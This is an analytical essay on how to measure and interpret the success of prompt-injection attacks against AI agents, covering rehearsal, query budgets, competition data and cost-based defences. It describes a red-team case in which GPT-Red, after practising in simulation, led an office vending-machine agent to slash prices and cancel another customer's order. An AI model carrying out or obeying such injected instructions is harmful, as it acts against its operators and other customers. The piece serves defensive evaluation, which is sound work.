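The right measure of an attack's success depends on whether the attacker can rehearse. Someone who emails a stranger's AI agent may get only one try at that person, but can often practise on a copy first and send only the prompt that worked. For such an attacker, the success rate of the best prompt found is more informative than the success rate per attempt. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before attacking a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

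The effort needed for a first success can also be misleading. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search needed a median of 73.5 queries, but Nasr and colleagues calculated this only from the 47% of scenarios in which it succeeded. With the failures included, the median would exceed the search's limit of 800 queries.

### Gaps in the evidence

These tests involve stronger defenders and much more determined attackers than the academic co-training experiments. A successful attack is valid evidence of a weakness, however the testers found it. Success rates are harder to interpret because the testers did not sample the attacks from a defined population.

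In the Gray Swan competition, people chose which scenarios to attack, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. One participant's set of near-identical prompts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the human tests by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but differences in who attacked and how much they had already learned could also explain the increase.

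Companies decide which results to publish, and they have little incentive to describe a defence that failed to improve or an attacker that found nothing. The Atlas account gives an example of an attack but no attack success rate. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. This is reasonable because the tests no longer distinguish between models, but it makes long-term comparisons harder.

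More recently, Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition on two Google models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had developed some of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro would probably have looked better even if it were no more robust, an effect Google's own replay test showed with Gemini 2.5.

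### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers reply that a defence can be useful without a guarantee. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and aims to steadily increase the effort and resources an attack requires. Shi and colleagues add that layered defences push attackers towards methods that take more resources and are easier to detect.

This argument resembles the disturbance penalty in the control game, where an opponent penalized for effort attacks only when the harm outweighs the penalty. If every query had the same chance of success, the drop in success rate from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra would raise the average number of queries needed for a success from about 27 to about 476. At an assumed one cent per query, the cost would rise from $0.27 to $4.76. That increase might deter someone seeking a small discount, but not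 someone trying to steal a company's passwords.

Reusable attacks weaken the argument. Shi and colleagues found highly successful prompts against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10 each, and each prompt worked across many conversations. A $10 prompt used on 1,000 people costs one cent per target. Adversarial training also did not always make the search longer. TAP needed half as many queries to find its best calendar prompt against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 as against Gemini 2.0, and that prompt was nearly as successful as the one for Gemini 2.0.

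Breaking a defence may take fewer resources than testers measured, because they may have missed a more efficient attack. Nasr and colleagues contrast such defences with cryptography, where breaking a system can require more computation than anyone has. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable security. The resources needed can also fall over time. OpenAI expects its own attacker to improve as the underlying language models do, and outsiders can benefit from better models too.
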